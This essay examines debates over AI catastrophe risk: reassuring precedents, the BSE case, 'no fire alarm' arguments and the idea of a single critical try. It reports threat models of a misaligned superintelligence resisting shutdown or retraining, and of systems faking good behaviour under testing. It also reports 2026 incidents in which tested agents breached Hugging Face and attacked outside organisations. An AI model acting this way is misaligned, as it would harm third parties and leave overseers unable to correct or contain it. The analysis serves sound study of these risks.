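# When AI risk pessimists reject reassuring precedents because AI is new

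## How a precedent reassures and how a difference can defeat it

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are often told that aircraft, new drugs, electricity and nuclear weapons also did harm or threatened it, and that societies learned to live with each of them. A *reassuring precedent* is a past danger that people managed well enough and that someone now cites as a reason to expect the same of AI. Those who stay worried often respond with a *novelty dismissal*, the claim that AI is too different from the precedent for the precedent's good outcome to count as evidence.

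The disagreement matters for policy. If the precedents hold, familiar tools such as safety rules, lawsuits and repairs after accidents should be enough with some adaptation, but if they don't, the case for halting the most advanced AI development becomes much easier to make. The question has also spread beyond specialists. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, Ezra Klein asked whether AI will change society so completely that comparisons with past technologies no longer work.

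### The reassuring argument

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier technologies were dangerous.
2. Certain causes kept the harm from them within bounds.
3. AI is like those technologies with respect to those causes.
4. So the harm from AI will probably stay within bounds too.

Harm is "within bounds" if a society can survive it, repair it and learn from it, even if a great many people die. Harm stays within bounds for different reasons in different cases. After an air crash, engineers can study the wreckage and change the next design. A drug regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it.

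Nearly the whole argument appears in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a short September 2025 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF counts about half a dozen technologies that reshaped modern life, including electricity and digital computing. They brought accidents, pollution and climate change, but ITIF judges their overall effect overwhelmingly good. It concludes that AI's risks will be manageable in the same way, through "evolving rules, practices, and system refinements". It also concedes a point that pessimists would welcome, that the record would be "much less reassuring" if AI really were unlike any earlier technology.

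A critic of a reassuring precedent can argue that the earlier harm was worse than people remember, or that luck kept it small, as some suspect happened in the decades without nuclear war. A critic who instead dismisses the precedent because AI is new accepts that it turned out well for a reason, but denies that the reason still holds for AI.

### The two sides

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They fear *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and science, and *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90%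 unless governments respond soon and aggressively. MIRI argues that an AI able to carry out long, difficult tasks will behave as if it has a goal and will work around obstacles, as a chess program does when an opponent spoils its plan. It also argues that developers cannot reliably choose the goal, because they grow such systems by training them on data and do not design their inner workings. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would treat human attempts to correct it as another obstacle. MIRI grants that engineers usually succeed by failing and trying again, but expects that method to break down for a system so new that people might not survive its failures. This is a selective use of history, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not reject the past altogether. *A Cursed Problem*, an online supplement to their book, sets out to examine how informative various historical comparisons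 are.

The most developed argument for treating earlier technologies as a precedent for AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that its effects will arrive as slowly as those of earlier inventions, not that those effects will be minor. Inventors find a method, companies build products on it, people start to use the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Electric power hardly showed in American productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect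 AI to take decades too, partly because of safety, since organisations will not trust an AI system with consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical ones. For example, if a robot sent out for paperclips stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the causal claim at the core of the view. They say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They think the usual notion of superintelligence is incoherent and prefer to ask how much *power* a system has, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They define misalignment much as the pessimists do, but call its catastrophic form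 a "speculative" risk, one whose true size may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the Earth until further measurements settled the matter. They favour more research to find out how large the risk is.

Their position has since taken on more of the pessimists' concerns. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI automates AI research itself. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. This qualification is useful because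 he names in advance the kind of difference that would defeat his own precedent.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, defends continuity on different grounds. In a 2026 essay he accepts that AI may come to drive nearly all economic growth but denies that its risks are unique. He argues that major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. Farming ended whole hunter-gatherer cultures through war, slavery and displacement, and from their point of view that was the end of everything, though humanity went on. He thinks a future full of digital minds would likewise be a continuation, and that people who equate the end of humanity with the end of the world draw the moral boundary too narrowly. This is not a reassuring precedent in the sense above, because the harm to the hunter-gatherers was not bounded for them. A reader who cares chiefly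 about people now alive could cite the same history as a warning. Barnett does predict that humans and AIs will live together peacefully, but the farming example does not support that prediction.

### What makes an analogy strong or weak

The reassuring argument works by analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the basic form. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q or something like it. Here S is the older technology, T is AI, and Q is bounded harm. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* covers features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart.

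Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out analogies in the 1960s as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Reading across the table shows similarities, such as that aircraft and AI can both kill people. Reading down a column shows connections within a single case, such as the one between a crash leaving wreckage and engineers then repairing the fault. The reassuring argument needs both, because it relies on the similarities to infer that a connection in the first column also holds in the second.

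Bartha shows that adding up similarities and subtracting differences is a bad way to judge an analogy, although David Hume thought that every departure from similarity weakened the evidence in proportion. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments, but nobody should expect congruent segments to gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Extra similarity can even weaken an inference. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which resemble Mars today more closely than they resemble the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

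By this standard, a fair amount of what both sides say about AI is irrelevant. ITIF observes that the mathematics of neural networks goes back to the 1940s, but that doesn't affect whether people could contain a powerful system built from a neural network. AI is the first technology to hold a conversation, but that is irrelevant too until someone connects it with whatever kept earlier harms in check.

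Hesse's remedy was to require that the feature the arguer carries over have a causal connection with the known similarities, and that the essential properties and causal relations of the source not be among the known differences. For example, scientists built the theory of heat conduction on an analogy with flowing fluid, then discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Since conservation is central to the theory of fluids, Hesse judged the analogy unacceptable from then on. Bartha thinks she was close but too strict, because which differences are essential depends on what one is trying to infer. On his account, the arguer first states exactly how the good outcome came about in the source. A critic then looks for a *critical disanalogy*, a feature that this connection depends on and that the target lacks. For reassuring precedents, where the connection is causal, a difference between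 AI and the precedent is therefore a *relevant difference* only if it affects the cause of the good outcome.

The two sides disagree less here than one might expect. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, the LessWrong user MinibearRex (2012) relays a summary of a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, according to which reasoning from one thing to another works only if the two are especially similar "on a deep level". The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that no feature is deep or shallow in itself. A hammer and a mask may share a texture and a balance of colours, which matters little when working out the cost of carrying them but is central when choosing wall art. This is Bartha's correction of Hesse in plainer terms. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, likewise separates analogies that help people form concepts from those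 that support predictions, and offers a causal account of the predictive ones.

An analogy can have force even when nobody knows the cause, which favours the optimists a little. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no mechanism linking this property to the other twelve. ITIF's list of technologies works the same way. A long run of good outcomes is some evidence about the next case, but without an explanation for the run, we cannot tell beforehand whether the next case will break it. Franklin ended with "Let the experiment be made", but whether people could survive the corresponding experiment with AI is one of the points in dispute.

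### A precedent that failed: scrapie and BSE

British scientists drew reassurance from a precedent in the late 1980s. In November 1986 cattle had begun to fall ill with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal disease that leaves tiny holes in the brain. Sheep had long suffered from a similar disease, scrapie. *Protecting the Public's Health during Novel Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Cummings, 2024) reconstructs the scientists' inference: BSE is similar to scrapie, scrapie has not passed to humans, so BSE will not. The facts about scrapie were well established. It had been endemic in British flocks for some 250 years, and large studies had found no link between eating sheep meat and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the best-known human illness of the same family. In Hesse's format, the comparison in the late 1980s looked like this:

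| | Scrapie in sheep | BSE in cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Characteristic holes in brain cells | Same pattern |
| | Abnormal prion protein (an infectious protein) in the brain | A bovine counterpart |
| | Can infect other animals | Early cases fitted infection through feed made from sheep |
| Unknown | The scrapie strain | Same strain, or another? |
| Projected outcome | No known human infection | No human infection |

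A government working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. It added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this was wrong.

Whatever the full biology, people's safety from scrapie depended on what the infectious agent could do. The identity of the agent therefore mattered, while the differences between cattle and sheep in size, price and temperament did not. When scientists were eventually able to run strain-typing studies, which tell one agent of this family from another, they found that BSE was distinct from scrapie and from every other naturally occurring disease in the group. In 1996 the surveillance unit in Edinburgh identified a new variant of CJD, mostly in young people, and the health secretary told Parliament that BSE was its most likely cause. By June 2022 the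 variant had killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

The unknown in the table should have troubled people well before the strain-typing results arrived. The European Environment Agency pointed out in 2001 that policy-makers could not be sure the BSE agent had come from scrapie. Cummings goes further and argues that the reassuring record was itself a reason to doubt that origin. If centuries of eating infected sheep had not made people ill, she reasons, eating was evidently a poor route for carrying scrapie between species, so infected feed was an odd explanation for an epidemic in cattle. That seems too quick, since a disease might pass easily by mouth to one species and not to another. She is more persuasive about how the comparison helped. Knowing which sheep tissues carried the most infection helped officials decide, within a few years, which cattle tissues to keep out of human food.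 As Bartha's account would lead one to expect, the analogy was a fair guide to that decision but a bad guide to whether beef was safe.

### Losing a comfort and finding a danger

A sceptic who told Southwood in 1989 that nobody had shown the two agents to be the same would have been right, but would still have had no evidence that beef could kill anyone. A writer in Prospect magazine made the matching point in 1996 about the official line that there was "no scientific evidence" of BSE jumping to people, which meant only that there was no evidence either way. The evidence of danger came from patients, and even the first ten cases were only circumstantial evidence.

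Dismissing reassuring precedents because AI is new can at most return people to the estimate that the rest of their evidence supports. Suppose someone who ignored history would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The precedents then persuade this person to cut the odds fivefold, to 1 to 45, or about 2%. If AI's novelty made the precedents irrelevant, the estimate would go back to 10%. If it only weakened them, they might still justify a twofold cut, to odds of 1 to 18, or about 5%. Neither change could raise the estimate to 90%. These numbers are invented, but the same limit applies to any others.

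MIRI's 90% figure therefore needs separate support. MIRI tries to supply it with the claims about goals, training and power described above, but those claims are contested. A reviewer of the Yudkowsky and Soares book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, finds that the case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone could accept every argument that dismisses a precedent because AI is new and still be undecided on all three.

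Still, rejecting a precedent can matter a great deal to anyone whose confidence came mainly from precedents, even if it only removes a reason for reassurance. Sometimes one feature of AI both removes reassurance and gives a reason to worry. A system that behaved well under testing in order to misbehave later would make testing fail as a safeguard, and would itself be dangerous. But showing that tests could miss such a system does not show that one exists, so the two claims need separate evidence.

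### Four questions for any dismissal

Anyone who wants to judge a novelty dismissal has four things to find out.

1. What made the precedent turn out well?
2. Which feature of AI, according to the pessimists, removes that cause?
3. How much of the cause does it remove, for today's systems and for much stronger ones?
4. What evidence shows this?

Scrapie was a reassuring precedent because its agent did not infect people through food. The agent in cattle was different, and the difference removed enough of that protection for some people to die, as strain-typing and the human cases showed. AI cases will rarely be this clear. Several causes often worked together to make a precedent safe, and AI may weaken only one of them, so dismissing the precedent can be partly right.

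The two sides most often talk past each other over the distinction between present and future systems. Narayanan's framework covers AI up to some discontinuity, while MIRI's argument concerns AI after one. MIRI holds that many problems in aligning a superintelligence do not show up in weaker, safer systems. If so, good behaviour in today's AI is weak evidence against the pessimists, but they also have little direct evidence for their own view. Much of the argument is over what can be used in place of that evidence.

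## The claim that there will be no fire alarm

Many people who are calm about AI expect to see trouble coming in time to deal with it. Yudkowsky attacked one version of this expectation in a 2017 essay on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental task people can. Researchers often said at the time that AGI was too far off for useful safety work. Yudkowsky took them to be waiting, without quite admitting it, for a later event that would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start. He predicted that no such event would happen before someone had an AGI running.

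### From a smoke-filled room to AGI

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people who ignore smoke will often leave when an alarm sounds. He thinks this is because the alarm creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody hears it, knows that everybody else heard it, knows that the others know this too, and so on. Nobody then risks looking foolish by walking out.

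His evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, let white smoke in through a wall vent, and watched through a one-way mirror as the room filled.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
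| Three students, no actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If the students in each group of three had acted as they would have alone, at least one of them would have reported the smoke in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of the groups. But in five of the eight groups, nobody reported it, and the students stayed in the room until they were coughing. Students who hadn't reported the smoke told the experimenters afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

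The students may have been afraid of looking frightened, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. Yudkowsky uses both but stresses embarrassment, which he thinks people mistake for doubt about the danger. The difference matters for AI because better evidence should help people who are misreading the situation, but people who are embarrassed also need some sort of permission to act.

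The argument that he builds on this has four steps.

1. People in a group hold back from acting on an ambiguous danger, partly to avoid looking foolish.
2. A signal whose meaning everyone accepts can release them.
3. Nothing short of AGI itself will be such a signal for AGI.
4. So people who wait for the signal will start too late to do much good.

Most of the essay defends the third step. Yudkowsky starts with inventors who did not foresee their own success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading projects knew even less, and most of the world learned of atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima.

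He adds that researchers judge how far away a goal is by how hard their work feels with present tools. Frontier work always feels hard, because nobody pays experts to do what a student could do in a week, so the feeling will not change as AGI approaches. To check whether researchers had a better method, he once asked a panel of well-known AI scientists to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. He also cites a survey in which Grace and colleagues (2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would outdo people at all work. The median forecast was 44 years when the question was about "every task" and 121 years when it was about all occupations. The second group had first estimated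 dates for several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later, but a gap of 77 years is hard to reconcile with a settled view.

His last argument for the third step is that a sceptic can reasonably respond to any milestone by saying that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play chess without much general ability.

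The fourth step depends on another claim about institutions. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, sensible people would start preparing at once. He thinks a society that ignored the thirty-year warning would also handle a five-year warning badly, because it would still have the habits that made it fail the first time.

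### An argument from history

Nearly all of this is an argument that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Yudkowsky uses the Wrights and Fermi as precedents, and the experiment with students in a smoky room was not about AI. AI's novelty comes in only when he remarks that experts dispute the signs of AGI even more than they disputed the signs in "much simpler cases like flight and nuclear engineering". He is hardly rejecting reassuring precedents because AI is new, since he denies that earlier technologies gave clear notice.

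If Yudkowsky is right, something other than advance notice must have limited the harm from those technologies. Early aeroplanes could kill only a few people at a time, so engineers and governments could wait until planes existed to work on safety, and the lack of an alarm did no damage. The lack of an alarm for AI would matter only if starting late were too dangerous, and he needs a separate argument for that.

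Yudkowsky's two historical examples also show that insiders can be badly surprised, but not how often, and his prediction about AGI requires that they nearly always are. He chose two forecasts that turned out wrong, and someone else could choose forecasts of fusion power, which has stayed decades away since the 1950s. He anticipates this objection and doesn't claim that a technology forecast to be fifty years away usually arrives in two, only that forecasters feel the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

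The essay leaves out a sequel to the Fermi story. As the physicist Leo Szilard remembered it, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard, who was more worried than Fermi, helped that summer to draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to act before the evidence is clear. But it counts against his picture of paralysis, since a few physicists got a president's attention without any signal that everyone accepted.

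### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote the fullest answer, *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*. Grace (2021) agrees that people underreact to danger in company, but denies that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing as well, and people whose companions were actors told to stay calm still sat there. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly once someone in a warden's vest told them to go. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently been unwilling to leave their meals. Her evidence varies in quality, and includes a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms, but it does show that people often stay put even when an alarm is common knowledge. She thinks that those who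 do leave often do so because an authority such as a university will make trouble for them if they stay.

She is also unsure that the original experiment reveals a bias. Three people have more information than one, and the smoke was harmless, so the groups that stayed calm were right. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on fear. She would find it about as awkward to leave a quiet room because of banknotes falling past the window as because of smoke. She suspects that people dislike standing out for any reason, and calls anyone hampered by being watched "groupstruck".

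She describes a gradual process instead of an alarm. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, a third goes to look, and concern grows or fades depending on what they find. Her historical examples follow the same course. A few scientists worried that CFCs, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences judged the evidence strong, and national bans on some uses followed. Researchers who worried about splicing genes between organisms also began as a small group, and colleagues opposed them right up to the Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed how to restrict the work.

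Grace admits that she knows some of these cases only slightly. Her list includes Covid, where many governments acted without an agreed signal, but many of them acted late. It is little comfort that no danger comes with a fire alarm if people often respond too slowly. In a footnote, Grace writes that she is more worried about AI than average and suspects that coordinated action will come too late.

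Yudkowsky and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about whether waiting can ever be reasonable. Yudkowsky expects people to be about as uncertain shortly before AGI as they were in 2017, so waiting for more evidence would mean never acting. Grace expects both evidence and opinion to keep changing, so someone who is unconvinced today can reasonably keep watching, while correcting for the influence of the crowd. She also points out that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set them off and what everyone should then do. Researchers could likewise choose measurable AI benchmarks and agree on precautions.

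### Signals, incidents and changes in the rules

A warning about AI can be any of three things, which people often conflate when they cite the 2017 essay as if Yudkowsky had predicted no warning of any kind. A *capability signal* is evidence that AI can do something new or soon will, such as Deep Blue's win at chess. A *warning incident* is a real but survivable failure that reveals a larger danger. A *policy-changing warning* is anything that leads a government or an industry to change its rules, whether an accident or a report like the 1976 one on CFCs.

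Yudkowsky's prediction is about signs of AI capability. He accepts that these signs will appear and says only that people will always be able to argue about them. The smoke experiment and the Wright brothers' story don't imply that AI systems will do no visible harm before they do irreparable harm. Supporting that claim would take a different argument, for example that a dangerous system would behave well until it was too strong to stop.

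The record since 2017 mostly favours Yudkowsky on capability signals. Language models reached about 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019, less than a year after the panellist's forecast expired, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. According to the online explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, AI systems have now met the benchmarks that people once proposed as alarms, and few people took this as a sign that AGI was imminent. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the final years still pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots can now do this, and sceptics point to other things they lack.

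This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because common knowledge that a technology is a few years away is a very demanding standard. If Grace is right, almost no danger in history has met it. It is more useful to ask whether people acted anyway, and to some extent they did. The explainer notes that some people saw ChatGPT's release in 2022 as something like an alarm, and that much more work on AI safety followed. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 while experts still disagreed about how close AGI was. That is roughly the gradual process Grace described, though it does not tell us whether the response is big enough.

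### The 2026 agent incidents

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 can be used to test the other kinds of warning. On 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had reported the breach the week before, and that it happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

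Both were real failures that people could recover from. Whether they were warning incidents depends on what they revealed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so a sceptic can say that the models did the kind of thing the test called for, and that the engineers had simply failed to secure the test environment. A pessimist can answer that OpenAI intended the models to stay inside it, and that a more capable system might do far worse outside. The breach is good evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its own agents. It is weaker evidence of misalignment, because a system can do damage outside its intended environment while still pursuing the task it was set.

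The European Commission began to respond publicly in October. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October. News that day also included a speech in Dublin by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who said that the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, had sent requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

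On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* in October. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the breaches as failures to assess risk during internal research.

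By early December, the European response consisted of applying existing rules. The incidents had not changed those rules, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August, a date the law had set long before. In one respect this supports Grace's advice to write cautious policies well before an emergency, because officials could send a letter without first agreeing on what the breaches meant for the future of AI. But rules written in advance cover only what lawmakers choose to include, and they had chosen to leave out research, where the failures happened.

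### Two earlier accidents

Accidents do sometimes change the rules quickly. When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, it had lifeboat places for about half the people on board, and some 1,500 died. The ship had met the British requirements, under which the number of lifeboats rose with a ship's tonnage only up to 10,000 tons. The *Titanic* measured 46,000. The United States tightened its rules on ships' radio the same year. In January 1914 the main seafaring nations signed a treaty that required a lifeboat place for everyone on board and set up a patrol to look for ice. The First World War kept the treaty from taking effect on time, but shipping lines had begun adding boats within weeks of the sinking.

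Early deaths and warnings did not lead to a prompt national ban on leaded petrol in the United States. In October 1924, tetraethyl lead, an additive that made car engines run more smoothly, killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and made dozens more ill. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, New York City banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales the next year. Several leading medical scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months and reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban. The committee asked for longer studies, but the industry paid for most of the research over the following decades. The American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took full effect only in 1996.

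Both accidents were public and shocking, and both received ample expert attention, but they differed in how closely they resembled the larger danger. The *Titanic* disaster was an instance of the larger danger itself. Anyone could see that people had drowned because there were too few lifeboats, and lifeboats were cheap. The New Jersey workers had breathed concentrated lead, while the public would breathe traces of it for years, so the industry could accept that the deaths were terrible and still deny that they were evidence of the risk to ordinary drivers. Removing the lead would also have cost an important industry a great deal.

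The agent incidents look more like the second case. The pessimists fear AI systems far stronger than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and a company can regret the breach while denying that it is evidence about those stronger systems. Some things are better than in 1924, since a regulator with legal powers already exists and both companies have spoken publicly about what happened. Still, warnings of this kind can take a very long time to work. The United States took about seventy years to finish correcting its mistake over lead, and it could do so because the delay, though enormously harmful, did not destroy the country.

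## What it means to have only one try

Americans could still correct the mistake of adding lead to petrol decades after making it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could correct a serious mistake with superintelligence. A *critical try* is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt, and they expect building the first superintelligence to be one.

### From a list to an essay

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) argues that people must align AI on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone. This is the third point on the list and has become the best known, though critics and supporters still argue over much of the list, for example in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. His examples of a dangerous level include a system that can design molecular machines and pay somebody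 to assemble them, and one that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try. With unlimited retries, he wrote, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

He would accept an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He granted that people could gather information from weaker systems beforehand, but he worried that this information would have to be enough, since the first sufficiently bad error at the dangerous level would leave no chance to try again.

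The list treats time as a separate problem, because more groups will become able to build dangerous AI as computing power spreads and algorithms improve. Yudkowsky thought people would face a terrible challenge with a deadline but unlimited safe retries, or with a single critical try but unlimited time. He expects them to have both a deadline and a single try.

The 2025 book made the same argument. One reader's summary, which appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, compared the task to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency. Others thought Yudkowsky was claiming too much. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had complained that Yudkowsky often slid from "you must get the critical try right" to "you can learn nothing before it". On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky answered such complaints at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse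 of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Alluding to Murphy's law, he uses "curse" for any feature of a project that makes failure more likely. He builds the essay on three historical failures.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

Engineers could not physically repair NASA's Viking 1 lander once it was on Mars, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years of operation, controllers sent an update to protect its deteriorating battery. The new code overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that might have undone the damage. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold the plane up but do not make it weightless. A repair channel helps only with mistakes that leave the channel working. For AI, the repair channel is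 people's ability to switch a system off or retrain it, and a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to attack that ability.

Viking 1 illustrates this mechanism well, but its loss was a mild disaster. The lander had already sent back years of data, and one reader of the essay pointed out that more careful checking on Earth could have caught the mistake.

The loss of the Mars Observer is meant to show that careful checking may not be enough. NASA launched the probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it on 21 August 1993, about three days before it was due to enter orbit, according to Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing* (2025). The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked through a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven weightless months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers to test in and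 an excellent grasp of the physics, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of zero gravity. Yudkowsky expects safe AI experiments to differ far more from a superintelligence that could kill everyone than NASA's tests differed from the flight.

Nobody recovered the probe, so the cause remains a best guess, and other writers draw a different lesson from the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars* also names vapour in the fuel lines as the apparent cause, but attributes it to manufacturing defects and inspection mistakes. Nautilus presents the loss as a warning about penny-pinching. If these accounts are right, a more careful NASA might have succeeded on the first try, and the loss is weaker evidence of the limits of testing.

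Yudkowsky's last case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest. They reckoned that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to move troops into place. In May 1940 the Germans got through fast enough to defeat France. France had fought Germany before, and it could have lost some of the campaign's many clashes without losing the campaign, but it could not go back to 1929 and extend the forts.

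Several readers corrected the history. France built the Maginot Line largely to push any German attack towards Belgium, where the French field army could meet it. The forts did this, but the field army lost. The correction barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument, since the mistake was still in a plan that France could test only by fighting the war, and commanders had disregarded war games that had shown the risk of an attack through the Ardennes.

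### Many small tries and one large one

Yudkowsky invents a French official who scoffs at the warning that France will get only one try at the coming war. The official argues that France will have many tries because its soldiers will meet German soldiers many times. Yudkowsky calls this a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. A shoe company can redesign a shoe repeatedly, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, even if an AI developer can release, withdraw and patch a hundred models, it does not follow that people could recover from a failed superintelligence.

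The charge is fair against anyone who reasons like the French official, but it is not clear that the essayist's best critics do. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where the essay appeared, collected remarks by four researchers, including Christiano, that he thought the essay was answering. Another reader checked them against the 2022 list and judged Christiano's a mild exaggeration and the other three fair. These researchers mostly accept that people may face an attempt that has to succeed, but they think earlier attempts will make success much more likely. That is a claim about *transfer*, meaning how far lessons from safe trials hold in the conditions where failure would be final.

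People can also avoid the fallacy by denying that there is a larger contest to lose. If no AI system ever becomes able to end human control, then the small tries are the only ones, and people can keep making them. The French official was wrong because a war can be lost, as everybody in 1929 knew. The two sides disagree about whether AI development can be lost in the same way, so accusing someone of the fallacy cannot settle the question.

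### What the label says about the odds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, examined the idea of a first critical try in a 2024 essay. He points out that any act that relies on an assumption is a critical try if disaster would follow if the assumption were false. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water relies on nobody having poisoned it, and could not learn from being wrong. A scientist who runs a small experiment near a supervolcano relies on the experiment not setting off an eruption that ends humanity. Neither has much reason to worry, because the assumptions are almost certainly true. Calling an act a critical try therefore describes how bad failure would be but not how likely it is.

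Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get very hard things right the first time. NASA did so with the Moon landing, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach the necessary lessons. Success may not always depend on skill, either. Suppose a developer cannot tell whether an AI system is faking good behaviour. The developer is taking a frightening gamble, but if present training methods don't produce such fakery, it will be safe whatever precautions it takes.

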